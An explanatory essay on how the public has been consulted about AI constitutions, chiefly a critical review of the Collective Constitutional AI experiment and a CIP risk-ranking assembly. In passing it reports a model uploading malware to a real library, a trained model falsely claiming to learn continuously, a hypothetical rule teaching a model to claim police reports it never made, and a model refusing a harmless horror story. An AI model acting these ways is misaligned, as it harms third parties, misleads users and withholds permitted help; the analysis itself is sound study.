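# Public input into AI constitutions when participants lack technical knowledge

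## AI constitutions and what participants would need to know

An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or judge an AI model's behaviour. A principle is a general statement of how an AI should behave, such as "the AI should protect people's privacy", rather than a verdict on one particular answer. Companies wrote the first AI constitutions. Since 2023, some of these companies, along with civic organisations, have also asked the public how AI systems should behave, and in a few cases have used the answers to train a model or change a rule. Most of the people who answered had little technical knowledge. They could say how they wanted an AI to behave, but often couldn't predict how a given rule would affect its behaviour.

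Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its document a constitution; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Model Spec; and Microsoft has a code of conduct. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Anthropic's constitution, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that the word "constitution" matters little and can mislead, because the document works less like a law for the model to obey than like a guide to raising it. Developers can include such a document in a model's instructions, but Carlsmith considers its use in creating and grading training data more important.

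### How a written principle changes a model

Anthropic described its training method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The starting point is a language model that has learned to continue text from an enormous quantity of writing and has no settled way of treating the people who use it. Until then, developers had mostly paid people to compare such a model's answers, and had trained it towards the answers those people preferred. Constitutional AI gives much of the comparing to a model instead:

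1. The model receives a prompt, for example a question about getting into a neighbour's wifi network, and produces two candidate answers.
2. A second model receives the prompt, both answers and one principle from the constitution, with the question of which answer fits the principle better.
3. The developer stores the result as a preference, in the form of a probability (0.8 for answer A, say, and 0.2 for answer B).
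4. After a great many comparisons the developer trains a scoring model to reproduce them. If A scores *a* and B scores *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).
5. The developer then adjusts the original model, through repeated trial and scoring, until its answers tend to earn high scores.

In an earlier stage of the same method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, then trains on the rewritten versions.

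In these steps, the principle's wording influences thousands of small comparisons, and the model learns whatever those comparisons have in common, which may or may not be what the drafters intended. The finished model does not contain the principle as a rule it can look up.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic still uses its constitution to generate training examples and rank responses. The May 2023 version was a set of instructions, which the company replaced partly because Claude had difficulty applying them to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new version is 84 pages long and mostly explanation, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. A public vote produces short statements, which are much easier to add to a list than to a long argument about good judgement.

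### Who writes the documents now

Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit several Claude models with feedback and first-draft text, and thank sixteen named outside commenters, including AI-safety researchers, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a Catholic bishop and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. The acknowledgements mention no survey or assembly of the public, although Anthropic had trained an experimental model on a publicly drafted constitution in 2023. At a Harvard panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity*, Zittrain noted that Anthropic had been open that the document is not a constitution in the law-school sense of one that flows from the governed. It is also not easy for a layperson to read, because it was written chiefly for the model and favours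 precision over accessibility.

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec, first published in 2024, mainly for human readers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of staff have contributed wording. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional organised consultations, and the company credits these with many changes since the first release.

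Microsoft released a first draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The company had consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). It then opened the draft to public comment for six weeks. It plans to publish a revised version later in the year to guide model development from 2027; no current Microsoft model has trained on the code. Some of the questions Microsoft asked call for technical knowledge, such as whether a concept like "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate and how the rules should deal with systems made up of several AI agents. Anyone can answer others, such as how an AI should interact with someone in a sensitive state. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave that example in a Reuters interview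 carried in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

At all three companies, employees write the text and outsiders comment on it. The outsiders Anthropic names are mostly specialists of some kind.

### What a participant may not know

Factual ignorance here means not knowing facts that a principle's effects depend on. A participant may not know what models can do, how a written principle affects training, or what a principle does across millions of conversations. A briefing can fill one of these gaps without filling the others. Participants would need all three kinds of knowledge to judge the effects of "the AI should report illegal activity", a principle that many people would probably accept at first hearing.

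Participants would first need to know what models can do. A chatbot in a browser window takes in text and returns text. It usually can't contact the police, and it can send a report only if a developer has connected it to email or a similar tool. Someone who votes for this principle may instead picture a witness who sees a crime and calls the police. Even with such a tool, the model has little information for judging whether a crime took place. Askell and colleagues note that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves or their intentions, and OpenAI notes that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards outside the conversation. An apparent confession might be a scene from a novel, a law student's exercise or a victim's attempt to describe what happened.

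People who know AI only as a chat window may make the opposite error and underrate systems that act on their own. According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was dealing with a simulated internet. Such a system can presumably also misjudge whether a crime is real. What participants learn about AI also goes out of date. A participant briefed in 2023 would have learned about chatbots, but OpenAI has since had to add rules for autonomous agents.

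Training on a principle could also teach a model behaviour that nobody intended. If the reporting principle were used in the comparison step described above, a model might have to choose between an answer that reads "I have reported this to the authorities" and one that explains that the system cannot contact anyone and urges the user to do so. Judging by the principle alone, it might well prefer the first, although no report was made. Enough of these comparisons would train a system to claim reports that it never made. The example is hypothetical, but developers share the worry behind it. Askell and colleagues write that training on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. Their example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", which could teach a model that it cares more about covering itself than about the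 person in front of it if the rule is applied even where it does that person no good. They present this as their current understanding and illustrate the risk without measuring it. A reporting rule might similarly teach a general suspicion of users.

OpenAI lists several reasons why its own models depart from its own text:

- training can lag behind a revision of the Model Spec;
- it can teach something inconsistent with the Model Spec by accident;
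- it cannot cover every situation that arises in use;
- a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, acknowledged at the Harvard panel that Claude does not always follow its constitution. A participant who votes for a principle therefore cannot be sure that the model will always follow it, and even the developers have to test whether it does.

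Scale is perhaps the easiest of the three to explain, but also the hardest to keep in mind. People tend to judge the reporting rule by imagining a single guilty user. Askell and colleagues recommend imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message, because the way a model answers is more like a policy than an individual choice. Their example is a question about which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so an answer that says what not to mix is probably fine. But some tasks are so dangerous that a model could have reason to refuse everyone even if only one user in a million is malicious.

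The same exercise applied to reporting shows that most reports could be wrong. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a service handles 10 million conversations a day, that one in 10,000 reveals a crime worth reporting, and that the system catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would send 900 correct reports a day and about 100,000 false ones. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that reveal a crime, *s* the share of those that the system catches and *f* the share of innocent conversations that it flags, the proportion of correct reports is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here that is 0.9 per cent. For even half of the reports to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 9 in 100,000. The calculation also leaves out the people who would stop asking for help, such as victims, worried parents and addicts who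 want to know whether a dose is safe.

Someone who learned all this might drop the principle, narrow it to threats of violence, or keep it because they think one missed murder is worse than any number of mistaken reports. The facts change the options, but people still have to choose between them. OpenAI argues that an AI system's intelligence alone cannot settle which trade-offs to make between values, and the same argument applies to human experts. Experts' knowledge is also limited. OpenAI says it has so many contributors and reviewers because nobody can keep the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head at once. The difference between a layperson and a developer is therefore large, but it is one of degree, and it concerns the facts much more than the values. However, people usually phrase principles in a way that mixes facts and values.

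### Four responses

Organisers have dealt with the lack of knowledge in four ways, often in combination. They can screen out the uninformed, as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, did in 2023 when they recruited people with some familiarity with AI. The participants then understand the question, but they no longer represent everyone the model will affect. Organisers can instead give people briefing materials, such as texts, videos or talks, that supply background facts and arguments before anyone answers, though somebody has to choose those facts. A third option is to let participants deliberate with experts at hand, which takes more time and money per person. Finally, organisers can ask something that needs less technical knowledge, such as which of several answers is best or what a good adviser would pay attention to. Whoever turns the replies into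 rules or training data then has to do the technical work.

These designs often draw on two ideas from democratic theory, representative sampling and deliberation. Representative sampling means choosing participants, usually with some random selection, so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. A random sample of 1,000 estimates a percentage to within about three points, with 95% confidence. Sampling this way avoids hearing only from enthusiasts, but if most of the public has never heard of training data, most participants won't have either. Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants exchange reasons before giving their final views. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) adopt Thomas Hobbes's idea that a person's will is the preference they hold at the end of deliberation, and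 propose that powerful AI should answer to humanity's will in that sense. They leave open how to combine millions of individual wills into one decision. A deliberative poll uses both sampling and deliberation. Organizers survey a representative sample before and after participants are briefed, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. The result estimates what the public would think under these better conditions, so a company that acts on it may find that the actual public disagrees.

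The main exercises differ a good deal in what they asked and whom they asked. Besides the companies and the Collective Intelligence Project, the organisers include Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the Meaning Alignment Institute (a non-profit research group), Remesh (a company that runs large online dialogues) and the Belgian government.

| Date | Organiser | People | Question asked |
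|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI | About 1,000 in the US | Which risks from AI matter most? |
| 2023 | Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 in the US | Which rules should an AI chatbot follow? |
| 2023 | OpenAI, through grants to ten teams | Varied by team | How could the public help to decide AI behaviour? |
| 2023 | Meaning Alignment Institute, on an OpenAI grant | About 500 in the US | What should a chatbot attend to when someone brings it a hard personal choice? |
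| 2023 | Stanford with Meta | About 1,500 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide AI chatbots? |
| 2024 | Belgian government | 60 residents of Belgium | How should Europe deal with AI? |
| 2024 | Remesh and academic partners | Samples of the US public, plus mental-health experts | What goals should answers about mental health serve? |
| 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 in several countries | Which of several answers to a prompt is best, and why? |
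| 2025 | Stanford with several companies | Samples in India and the US | How should AI agents behave? |
| 2026 | Microsoft | Open to anyone | What should change in the draft code? |

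## Collective Constitutional AI: a constitution written from public votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They turned the most widely accepted rules into a constitution and trained a language model on it, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. The experiment was one of a series of public exercises that the Collective Intelligence Project called alignment assemblies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. The team also published its data, its code and a long list of decisions it was unsure about, so readers can trace a layperson's proposed rule most of the way into the trained model.

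### Who could take part

The organisers first ran pilots that were open to people unfamiliar with AI. Participants were confused and submitted off-topic text, although the team had tried to teach them about the subject. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* quotes one contribution that begins "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one" and trails off into something about a vacation. That looks more like a careless or automated entry than a misunderstanding of AI, and Huang and colleagues describe the unscreened entries as "spammy". Inattention may have been as much of a problem in the pilots as lack of knowledge.

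For the main exercise, the team recruited people through the survey company PureSpectrum and screened them with two multiple-choice questions. The first asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month: the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, or none of these. The second asked what they had read news articles about in the last four months, with generative AI or ChatGPT listed alongside food, the US economy, social media and music. Only people who chose generative AI both times could take part. (The paper's main text can be read as requiring only one of the two, but its appendix and the blog post make clear that people needed both.) The other topics presumably made it harder to guess which answer would qualify someone.

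Both questions select for interest in AI rather than knowledge of it, though the two are probably loosely correlated. Someone who had read one article about students cheating with ChatGPT and argued about it with a relative would have passed, but a person who used ChatGPT every day at work and never talked about it would have failed.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. But that leaves 42 per cent who had not even heard of the best-known product, and the filter required much more than having heard of it, since participants had to have both discussed the subject and read about it within a few months. The share of recruits who passed the screening would be a better guide to how unusual the participants were, but the paper does not report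 it.

The organisers balanced the final sample of 1,002 people by age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance it by race, because they depended on PureSpectrum's demographic data. A sample can match the population on all four characteristics and still leave out most people who pay no attention to AI. The omission does little harm if those people would have voted like the rest, but they might be more fearful of the technology or want more explanation of what it does. Without a comparison group of unscreened people, nobody can tell whether the omission affected the results.

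The sample is best described as Americans who followed the news about AI, balanced by four demographic characteristics. Most public descriptions were less careful. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* refers to "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a memo for policymakers published two months after the blog post, calls the sample "roughly representative". Neither mentions the filter, so a policymaker who read only the memo would not have known that the organisers had excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

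### What participants saw

The web page opened with "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" It described a chatbot like ChatGPT, Claude or Google Bard that could converse, provide information, write essays and computer code, and help with scientific research. The organisers said that they wanted the AI to behave in line with the public's values, and that the votes would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. The only other background material was an optional set of frequently asked questions.

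According to the instructions, the team would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". This is loosely true, but it suggests a chatbot that reads a rulebook before it answers. The instructions did not explain that a second model would apply each rule to pairs of answers during training, a step that can change what a rule does.

The instructions appeared above a modified version of Polis, an online platform that lets people vote on short statements and add their own, then groups participants by how they voted. Participants could answer each statement with "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, and could finish after 40. The team introduced the 30-vote minimum to reduce duplicate and nonsensical statements. The minimum may also have partly served as a briefing, since everyone who wrote a rule had already read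 30 examples.

The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average is 34, which is what one gets by dividing the votes by the number of statements submitted instead of the number of people.) A typical participant judged about one in seven of the 275 statements that remained after moderation, and nobody voted on the constitution as a whole.

Participants also could not talk to each other. They only read statements and voted on them, although Anthropic calls the exercise an online deliberation process. A participant who wondered what a statement would do in practice could not ask another participant or an expert during the vote.

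### The organisers' own statements

The organisers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first visitors to the Polis conversation would have something to vote on. The statements also showed participants what a suitable contribution looks like. In pilots without them, people were often confused and proposed rules that had little to do with a chatbot's behaviour. Some seeds were bland, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Others were deliberately contentious, including one on prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and one on protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful. Seven of the 21 drew on Anthropic's existing constitution.

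Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements from participants, so about one in eight of the public's 75 principles contains a sentence the organisers supplied. Five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's own constitution. This overlap suggests that the seeds had more influence than Huang and colleagues believe. They consider it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because there were 275 statements and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the seeds.

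The organisers' seed statements affect how to read comparisons between the public constitution and Anthropic's own. Anthropic's blog post lists public principles that resemble the company's, and its first example is the one about respecting "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". The organisers had adapted that seed from Anthropic's constitution, so participants endorsed the principle but did not arrive at it independently. The organisers also wrote the two seeds published as examples of public disagreement, one of which puts the common good above individual preferences, while the other puts personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

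### What moderation removed

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the Collective Intelligence Project cut to 275. It did the moderation alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance. It removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, but reworded some where it could. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Duplicates may well account for much of the reduction, but the paper does not report how many statements fell under each criterion.

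The moderators also removed statements that training could not implement, including "The AI should report illegal activity", the principle discussed in the previous section, and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Huang and colleagues explain that a model cannot report crimes, and that keeping it up to date with the news requires systems that changing a constitution cannot provide. A third rejected statement was that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI, which concerns who may use the product.

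These were reasonable technical judgements, but they meant that the organisers dealt with participants' lack of knowledge by deleting the statements that resulted from it. The person who wanted crimes reported may have cared mostly about victims, and a trainable rule could have served that aim, such as urging a user who describes a crime to contact the police. Finding this out would have required going back to the participant with an explanation, which is difficult in an anonymous online vote. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with its moderation decisions.

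### How the consensus score works

The organisers then used a Polis measure called group-aware consensus, rather than a simple vote count, to decide which of the 275 statements had enough support. The measure scores statements higher when every opinion group tends to accept them.

To find the groups, Polis arranges the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, recording an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that gives the clearest separation.

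Here there were two groups, with 708 and 386 members. That makes 1,094 people, although the study had 1,002 participants. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but Anthropic's blog post says that the picture of the groups uses the raw data, from before the team removed invalid participants and comments.

With two groups, the score of a statement *s* is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

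where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group votes "Agree". Polis estimates it as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), so that a statement without any votes starts at one half. With more than a few dozen votes the correction hardly matters, and the examples below ignore it.

If 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is just below 0.723, the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution. With 708 people in group A and 386 in group B, though, (708 × 0.9 + 386 × 0.8) / 1,094, or about 86 per cent, of all participants agree with it. If both groups agreed equally, a statement would need slightly more than 85 per cent agreement in each to reach 0.723.

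This strictness is deliberate. *Group Informed Consensus*, a short explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes the score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. A small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if everyone else supports it.

When the groups differ in size, the formula can give a statement a higher score because its support is less even. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups that make up 70 and 30 per cent of the participants, and a statement that 60 per cent of all participants approve. If both groups approve it equally, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If all of the small group and only three in seven of the large group approve it, the product rises to 0.43, although total support is the same. The same thing could happen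 with Anthropic's numbers. A statement that 73 per cent of group A and all of group B accept would score 0.73 and enter the constitution with about 83 per cent support overall, ahead of the statement above with 86 per cent.

Blair and colleagues' main objection is that the score relies on a single division of the participants. Two people in the same Polis group may disagree on another question, and the score does not reflect this. Blair and colleagues propose averaging over many divisions, each defined by who approves and who disapproves of some other statement. The Computational Democracy Project likewise cautions that the score can vary considerably with how the groups are drawn. The score also depends on the number of groups. Agreement of 90 per cent in every group gives 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, so a cut-off of 0.723 is meaningful only for these two particular groups.

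### The unsure votes

For a study of people with little technical knowledge, the "Pass / Unsure" button is probably the most interesting part of the interface. Polis divides agreements by all votes, including passes, so a pass lowers a statement's score exactly as much as a disagreement does. Take a statement with which 80 per cent of each group agree and 2 per cent disagree, while 18 per cent pass. It scores 0.64 and fails. A statement with which 86 per cent of each group agree and 14 per cent disagree scores 0.74 and gets in, although seven times as many people reject it. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

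Standard Polis also shows a statement less often as its share of passes rises, so confusing statements tend to collect fewer votes. Participants who pass because they realise they can't judge a rule therefore count against it, while those who don't realise this and click "Agree" because it sounds good count in its favour.

The published results allow only a rough estimate of how often people passed, something like one vote in twelve on a typical statement. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarisation index for each statement, equal to 1 minus the absolute difference between the share of agreements and the share of disagreements. It is close to 0 when nearly everyone votes the same way and close to 1 when the votes split evenly. The median was 0.25, and it fell only to 0.23 when they multiplied each statement's index by the share of votes that were not passes. The estimate is rough because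 it comes from comparing these two rounded medians.

If so, people rarely felt unable to answer. Perhaps the screened participants knew enough, or perhaps rules such as "The AI should be fair" do not seem to require any knowledge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse which statements drew the most passes. The voting data are public, so someone else could check whether people passed more often on statements with technical content or on politically contentious ones.

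### From statements to principles

The cut-off of 0.723 came from matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not from a view about how much agreement is enough. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, spread over 58 principles. They then took public statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they also had 95 ideas. The last statement they took scored 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so somewhat fewer than half of the statements were included.

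They did this because they knew that their training method worked with a constitution of that length and density, and they did not want to test it on a different one. They admit that there was no true reference point for the threshold. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas, the same votes would have produced a shorter public constitution that looked more consensual. Small random changes in how people voted could also have moved statements near the threshold across it.

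Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. The researchers didn't want an idea to get extra weight because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. Anthropic says the team debated this step and is still unsure about it, because keeping the duplicates would in some ways have better preserved the majority's opinion. Anthropic's own constitution contains a lot of repetition, including six uses of the word "harmless".

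The public process produced 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists beside the company's 58. The researchers did not weight the public principles, although they accept that some matter more to people than others. So "Choose the response that is more convenient" counts as much as the principle against threatening or eradicating humanity.

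The list also gives an impression of how participants pictured AI. One principle is that the model should not be "easily led astray from rules through tricks, such as claiming training mode", and whoever proposed it evidently knew how people get chatbots to drop their restrictions. Another is that the model should choose the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", which seems to come from a different picture of AI. So knowledge still varied a good deal among people who had passed the screening.

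Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as few words as possible, but the change turns a standard that many answers can meet into a ranking. A mild ghost story can meet the standard of not being scary, but under "Choose the response that is least scary", one of the 75 principles, it loses to a milder one, and any story may lose to a refusal. Participants had voted on statements in the original form because the team found it clearer for the public. The team considered keeping the original wording inside a fixed template for choosing the response most consistent with a given statement, but preferred the style it knew would work in training.

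### The two models

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution, called the Public model, and another on its own constitution, called the Standard model. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model from 2023, and Anthropic has since replaced the kind of constitution they used. The comparison is still useful because the researchers kept everything else the same, including the underlying data, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

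To compare the constitutions, the researchers labelled every principle with a word or two and looked for matches. Roughly half of the concepts overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

One difference may be related to participants' factual knowledge. Anthropic's constitution discourages answers that give the impression of medical or legal authority. The organisers offered participants a similar rule as a seed statement, but it did not make the final list. How good that rule is depends partly on how often a chatbot gets medical questions wrong, which participants had not been told, and partly on how easily people can see a doctor. Some participants may have had good reasons to want a chatbot's medical help anyway.

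The main scores were close:

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness", Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The first two rows indicate that the public's principles did not damage the model's abilities. The other two rows are Elo scores, based on 500 comparisons for each pair of models, in which people talked to both models at once and chose the reply they preferred. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, converts these wins and losses into points. Here, zero is Claude Instant 1.2's score.

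The last row is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues label it harmfulness in the table, which would make the Standard model worse, but call the same numbers harmlessness scores in the text, which would make it better. They then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful, which fits neither label. They describe the difference as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier blog post reports no significant differences. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead under the usual Elo formula means winning about 53 comparisons out of 100.

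The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test that asks about situations without giving enough information to answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The Public model had a lower bias score in all nine categories, and its score dropped especially far for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

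The Public model may instead have scored better on BBQ because it had learned to hold back, without having taken up any particular concern of the participants. The unbiased answer to an under-specified BBQ question is that one cannot tell. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, the Public model declined to give an opinion more often than the Standard model did. The study did not distinguish between these explanations, and it had only one model of each kind.

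On OpinionQA, the same reticence made the model trained on the public's principles answer slightly less like the American public than the Standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and a chatbot that declines to take sides won't answer surveys as they would.

### What the principles did in practice

Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts that might bring out the differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model gave the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. The public's preference for objectivity seems to have led to a better answer here.

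Other replies went wrong in ways participants could hardly have foreseen. One public principle reads "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the Public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to be learning continuously and becoming smarter with more data. The Standard model correctly answered that its knowledge was fixed by its initial training. Developers can train a newer version, but a model of this kind does not improve by itself from one conversation to the next.

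Huang and colleagues present the exchange as a case of each model answering in line with its constitution. But the public model's reply is also a false statement about the product, even though its constitution includes truthfulness in several places. The participants who voted for the principle probably wanted a system that really learns from its mistakes, but training on comparisons between texts could only reward replies that sound as if it does. The moderators had removed the statement about current events because a constitution could not deliver it, and the same objection applied to this principle. Similarly, the hypothetical reporting rule in the previous section could teach a model to claim that it had alerted the police.

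The Public model also refused to tell "a very scary story about death", while the Standard model told one. The researchers connect the refusal with the principle about being least scary. People who approved of a chatbot that isn't scary may have been thinking of threats or creepy behaviour, and might have been surprised to see it refuse to tell a horror story.

The researchers chose these replies because they differed, so they show what can happen but don't show how often it did. The researchers did not measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they state that they had no metric for this. For some principles, they asked the model whether it agreed. The Public model said it agreed with the principle against giving information without high confidence, but added that withholding or qualifying information because of lower confidence "could limit transparency". This reply is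 recorded as agreement in the published note.

### What the researchers would change

Huang and colleagues recommend changes to the training, including choosing prompts that suit the principles. Both models had trained on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles had little bearing on those prompts. Anthropic says this was likely a mistake, which the team noticed too late to correct. The researchers also recommend building tests of whether a model follows its constitution and getting human input on what to do when principles conflict, because they left such trade-offs to the model in this experiment.

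For communities with little experience of generative AI, the researchers also recommend teaching participants more about what such systems can and cannot do and giving them more time to deliberate. They took a different approach themselves, and their attempts to educate participants in pilots did not work, which is some reason for caution. The paper does not describe those attempts, so it is hard to know whether a longer or better briefing would have succeeded.

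They would also let participants discuss the statements with each other, which they think could produce a more reflective result. More structured questions might help too, because people can agree on a general principle and still disagree about how to apply it. The low polarisation in this study may hide a good deal of such disagreement. Almost nobody opposes a fair chatbot, but participants did not vote on what fairness requires when, for example, a user wants help with a one-sided campaign speech.

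Their simplest proposal is to show participants examples of model behaviour, so that they can connect an abstract principle with its results. For example, a participant could have seen the chatbot refuse to write a horror story before voting on whether it should be scary.

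## The Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies

The public constitution was part of a wider programme run by the Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded in early 2023. They gave the name "alignment assembly" to processes that ask a varied group of people what they want from AI and report the answers to whoever is about to make a decision. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) explains that the name refers both to aligning AI with collective values and to assembling people to discuss it. Where it could, the organisation found a "committed audience", a company or public body that promised in advance to consider the results.

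The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, a review of the first nine months, lists four things to settle before an assembly: the change it should bring about, the people to convene, the question and the tools. The list does not mention what participants would need to know, though that could come under tools.

The 2023 pilots differed widely on these matters, according to the programme's roadmap, also titled *Alignment Assemblies*. The first used Polis to ask people at the White House's Summit for Democracy, who were already close to policy, what generative AI would do to democracy. The second asked ordinary Americans which risks from AI mattered most to them, with OpenAI as the committed audience. Taiwan's digital ministry combined an online vote with workshops. Another pilot, with the Creative Commons Foundation, asked how the foundation should respond when companies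 train AI on works under its free licences.

### The risk ranking with OpenAI

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, matched as a group to the census on age, gender, income and region, said what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) doesn't mention screening participants for familiarity with AI or briefing them. The recruiters told people that the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs and that its researchers wanted to build AI in line with the public's values.

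Participants used AllOurIdeas, an online tool that shows two statements side by side and asks which one matters more. They could also add their own. After moderation there were 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. The tool scored each one by its wins and losses, so a score of 67 presumably means that a statement won about two comparisons in three. These were the top and bottom five, in shortened form:

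| "I want to make sure…" | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI; relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for fact-checking, detects hate speech and planned violence, and refuses harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
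| People do not get overly attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model does [not] just repeat what the user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI is free to speak as it wishes, as people are | 33 |
| AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

(The published wording of the seventh statement lacks the "not". If voters saw it that way, its low score shows nothing about flattery by chatbots.)

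The organisers' first finding was that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". They cite the two lowest-ranked statements as evidence but don't mention the third-lowest, which called for the strictest regulation. The moderators had removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because nobody could act on it. Participants favoured some regulation over none, but the votes can't show how many would have preferred to stop work on AI.

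Participants had written all of the top five statements. Citizens Foundation (2023), an organisation associated with AllOurIdeas, took this as evidence that the public had expanded the experts' agenda instead of merely validating it. This seems partly right, since the organisers had built their own statements around possible tests of AI models, while participants preferred to talk about oversight and public understanding. But broad statements also have an advantage when people choose between pairs. The third statement combines several demands, and hardly anyone could oppose the fourth. A seed statement about one narrow risk would probably lose to either, even among people who worried about that risk.

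The finding on overreliance has a similar weakness. It comes from the top-ranked statement, which was also about understanding AI, and from a later discussion with six participants. When the organisers sorted all the statements into 15 categories, the category for critical thinking and other mental abilities came twelfth by average score.

### Ranking risks that people have not met

ChatGPT had been public for about seven months when these participants voted. Few of them could have known anyone with a long attachment to a chatbot, and none had experienced the more exotic risks among the statements, such as an AI system that develops a survival instinct. To rank such risks, people have to judge how bad an outcome would be, which they can do from their own values, and how likely it is, which depends on facts that most of them didn't have.

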